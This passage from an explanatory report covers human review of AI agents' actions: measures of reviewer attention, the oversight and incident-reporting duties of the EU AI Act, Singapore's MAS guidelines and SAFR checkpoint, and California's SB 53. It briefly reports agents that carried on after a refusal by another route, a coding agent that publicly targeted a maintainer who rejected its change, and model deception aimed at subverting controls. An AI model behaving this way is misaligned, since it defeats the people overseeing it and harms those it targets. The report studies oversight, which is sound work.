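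Time per decision should be measured from when the reviewer opens the request. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time between the submission of a code change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while comments became fewer and shorter. The changes probably waited longer in a queue, and nothing suggests that reviewers spent longer reading them.

Even reading time is a poor measure of attention unless the difficulty of the request is taken into account. In Yan's experiment, people who answered all 18 prompts spent about eight seconds on each. Those who saw only the ten that a model had passed on to them spent about twelve, but they blocked no more of the overreaching actions. The model had removed mostly easy decisions, so more time per prompt didn't necessarily mean more care. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people take longer over more complex actions. Reviewers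 who spend four seconds on every action probably aren't reading much.

Harm found later is the most important measure, but it takes time to appear and leaves out anything nobody notices. The shop should link each incident to the original approval, even if months have passed. It can also give an expert enough time to judge a sample of old decisions properly, then compare the results with what reviewers decided under their normal workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this comparison to find out what everyday review is missing.

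These figures matter little if a refusal doesn't stop the action. Jarmak built an approval queue and later found that some scripts carried on without approval when a required component was missing. The shop can check for this by submitting a harmless request, rejecting it, and confirming that nothing happens. It should also watch what the agent does next, because one person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, but the agent carried on using a different approach.

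## What law and regulators require of human review

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but it sets no minimum catch rate for reviewers and doesn't limit how many requests one person may handle. The oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for, so they leave out most of the agents discussed so far. An agent that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit is likely to be high-risk, but a coding agent or the agent that deletes the shop's old accounts probably isn't.

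Singapore and California have rules of their own, with different legal force:

| Document | Who issued it | Is it binding? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | European Parliament and Council | Yes | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management | Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator | Not law, but MAS expects institutions to follow them | In two phases, October 2027 and October 2028 |
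| Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) | MAS with financial and technology companies | No | Voluntary, published in July 2026 |
| SB 53 | California's legislature | Yes | Since January 2026 |

### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

Article 14 is mainly a duty on providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put their name on them. They must design a system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. They can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using it) to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

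- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

The article doesn't mention approval gates, but some agents would be hard to oversee without them. An employer can disregard a ranking of job applicants but can't reverse a rejection email that an agent has already sent. For actions like that, the power to override is of little use unless the overseer can use it before the agent acts.

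Article 14 of the EU AI Act names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a law, but the duty it imposes is modest. Providers must make it possible for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, and a warning in the manual might be enough. The article doesn't require anyone to check whether overseers resist the bias, and it doesn't mention alert fatigue.

Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. They have to confirm only the identification, not what the deployer does about it. "Separately" implies that the second person can't just countersign, but Article 14(5) doesn't require hiding the first person's answer from the second, as a truly independent check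 would. The rule also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can be especially damaging in those areas.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' separate duties in full. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

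The word "support" may matter most, because a trained employee with full authority to refuse can't make much use of that authority if 400 requests arrive in a shift. But Article 26 doesn't define support and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so it is unclear whether an impossible workload would break the rule.

### Later dates, same wording

The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

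The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page labels every passage the amendment changed, and Article 14 has no such label.

Other changes do affect reviewers. The Act used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff learn, which is an easier requirement to meet. High-risk systems in use before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Agents change often, so many could lose this exemption quickly if replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

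The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. These could settle what "effectively" and "necessary support" mean in practice.

### Singapore's guidelines and its runtime framework

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its AI risk management guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Boards should oversee AI risks, and institutions should apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to those risks and review them regularly. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that institutions need an inventory of their AI and a way to assess its risks by October 2027, and strict human control over it a year later.

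Ignoring a MAS guideline isn't an offence in itself, but it can count against an institution when MAS assesses how well it manages risk. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents.

SAFR deals with agents directly but has no legal force. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain. The framework puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Suppose a bank's agent wants to send £48,200 to a supplier's new account:

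1. The agent submits a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence.
2. Software checks the agent's identity against a register.
3. It looks up the relevant controls, which can come from the bank's policies, regulations, product rules or the customer's own instructions.
4. A "disposition engine" compares the payment with those controls. It then denies the payment, escalates it to a person, executes it automatically, or lets it go ahead but flags it for monitoring.
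5. An audit log records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome. The software can only add entries, and any tampering leaves evidence.

These components come from Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026). If an existing agent can't produce the record itself, a gateway can intercept its outgoing requests instead, according to Fintech News Singapore.

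If the bank has a rule that a person must review every first payment to a new account, this payment waits. If the engine only flags the payment, the money leaves and the reviewer gets an alert. SAFR covers both basic designs, and the institution's rules determine which one applies. The four components control whether a request reaches a person and record the result, but none of them measures how carefully the person reviewed the request.

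### Reporting incidents to the authorities

The EU and California also require some companies to report serious incidents to the government. These duties are separate from a company's internal severity levels, so an incident can be rated severe internally without meeting the legal definition.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models |
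| To whom | The market surveillance authority in the country where it happened | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Main triggers | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Mostly severe harm, such as death or injury after someone steals a model's weights; also a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls |
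| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware | 15 days after discovery |
| Urgent cases | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or injury |

The EU deadlines are the latest a provider may report. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, though it can send an incomplete report first. It must also inform the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

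The amendment didn't postpone Article 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties for developers: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and reporting critical safety incidents. None of these duties requires people to approve what agents do.

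An SB 53 report must include the date and nature of the incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The state can share the report with the federal government or other agencies, but the public can't obtain it through a records request. Brookings notes that the attorney general can seek civil penalties against companies that break the law.

Both deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they do nothing about slow detection, which caused most of the delay in the Philadelphia case.

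### Ten incidents and the problem of waiting for harm

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue that harm-based triggers may miss incidents that deserve attention. They designed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten documented incidents, considering which criterion each would meet and what evidence was available at different times. They classified five incidents as "escalate", three as "discard" and two as "alert", which means that countries should share information or offer support.

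Both alerts involved agents. In one, a coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change. In the other, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for agents, in less than three minutes. The database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm had occurred, but a criminal with the same access could have done a great deal. The incident met the criteria because they cover near-misses, which Gomez and colleagues say no binding AI rules require companies to report.

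The AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reporting only after harm has happened. This is a problem when the developer sees the dangerous event but not its consequences. For example, a company may know that someone has stolen its model's weights but never find out what the thief did with them. Gomez and colleagues would require immediate escalation of three kinds of event whether or not harm follows: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of weights, and loss of the developer's control. The World Health Organization similarly requires even a single case of smallpox to be reported to it.

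Gomez and colleagues didn't measure how much time is lost by waiting for harm. They tested their own criteria on ten incidents they had selected, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some differently. But their basic point doesn't depend on that measurement, because a report triggered by harm comes too late to warn anyone of that harm.

A harm-based trigger would probably not have applied to the situation at OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but a loss-of-control trigger might have. Someone would still have had to recognise the situation as a loss of control, and the on-call staff apparently did not.

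Small harms with a common cause can also fall outside the reporting rules. If the same fault led an agent to lose a few hundred pounds at each of 5,000 companies, each loss might be too minor to report. EU rules already require financial companies to combine technology incidents that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues want AI rules to require the same.

Their criteria cover only incidents that AI helped to cause. This limit matters for human review because it excludes cases where people fail to pass on an AI system's correct warning. For example, they discarded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting.

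### A reviewer who approves everything

An employer might use an agent to screen job applicants and log every click the assigned overseer makes. If the overseer approves all 3,000 rejections the agent proposes in a year, each within two seconds, has the employer complied with the AI Act?

There is a good argument that an employer hasn't complied if its overseer never looks at the applications. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks, and an overseer who doesn't look can't do either. The employer could also have seen from its own logs that the overseer needed more time, training or support.

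Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns what overseers can do. A provider that supplies a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button may have met its obligation under the article even if the employer's staff ignore all three. Article 26 requires the employer to choose a suitable person and support them, but it doesn't require that person to spend a minimum time on each decision or ever refuse approval. Approving everything could even be correct, if every rejection the system proposed was sound.

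The employer might also pass an inspection because attention is hard to inspect. An official can quickly confirm that the overseer exists, attended the training and has a stop button, but would need an experiment to find out whether the review works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly tests of whether oversight is effective. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, some companies that need to document human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

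The first argument is closer to the purpose of the law, but the second probably better predicts how routine inspections will go, at least until the Commission publishes its guidelines. The log may not protect the employer if rejected applicants later bring a discrimination case, because 3,000 approvals at two seconds each would be strong evidence that nobody was reviewing the agent's work.

The biometric rule is clearer. If two people click "confirm" without comparing the faces, they have not verified the match, and a deployer that acts on that match breaks Article 14(5). The log entries would look the same if both people had compared the faces carefully.

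In Singapore, a bank could follow SAFR's steps with a reviewer who approves every request, because the log would correctly record that the software escalated each one and a person approved it. The MAS guidelines are more demanding in principle, since a bank that regularly reviews its controls should notice one that never stops anything. IMDA's framework for agents, which is also guidance rather than law, recommends regular audits of whether human oversight is still effective.

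That is the closest any of these documents comes to testing the reviewer, but it leaves open what an auditor should measure. Pan argues in a Business Times opinion piece that a bank may need to keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene, but should be able to explain which risk it controls. The results of planted test cases could show this where an approval log can't, but none of these rules specifically requires a company to run them.
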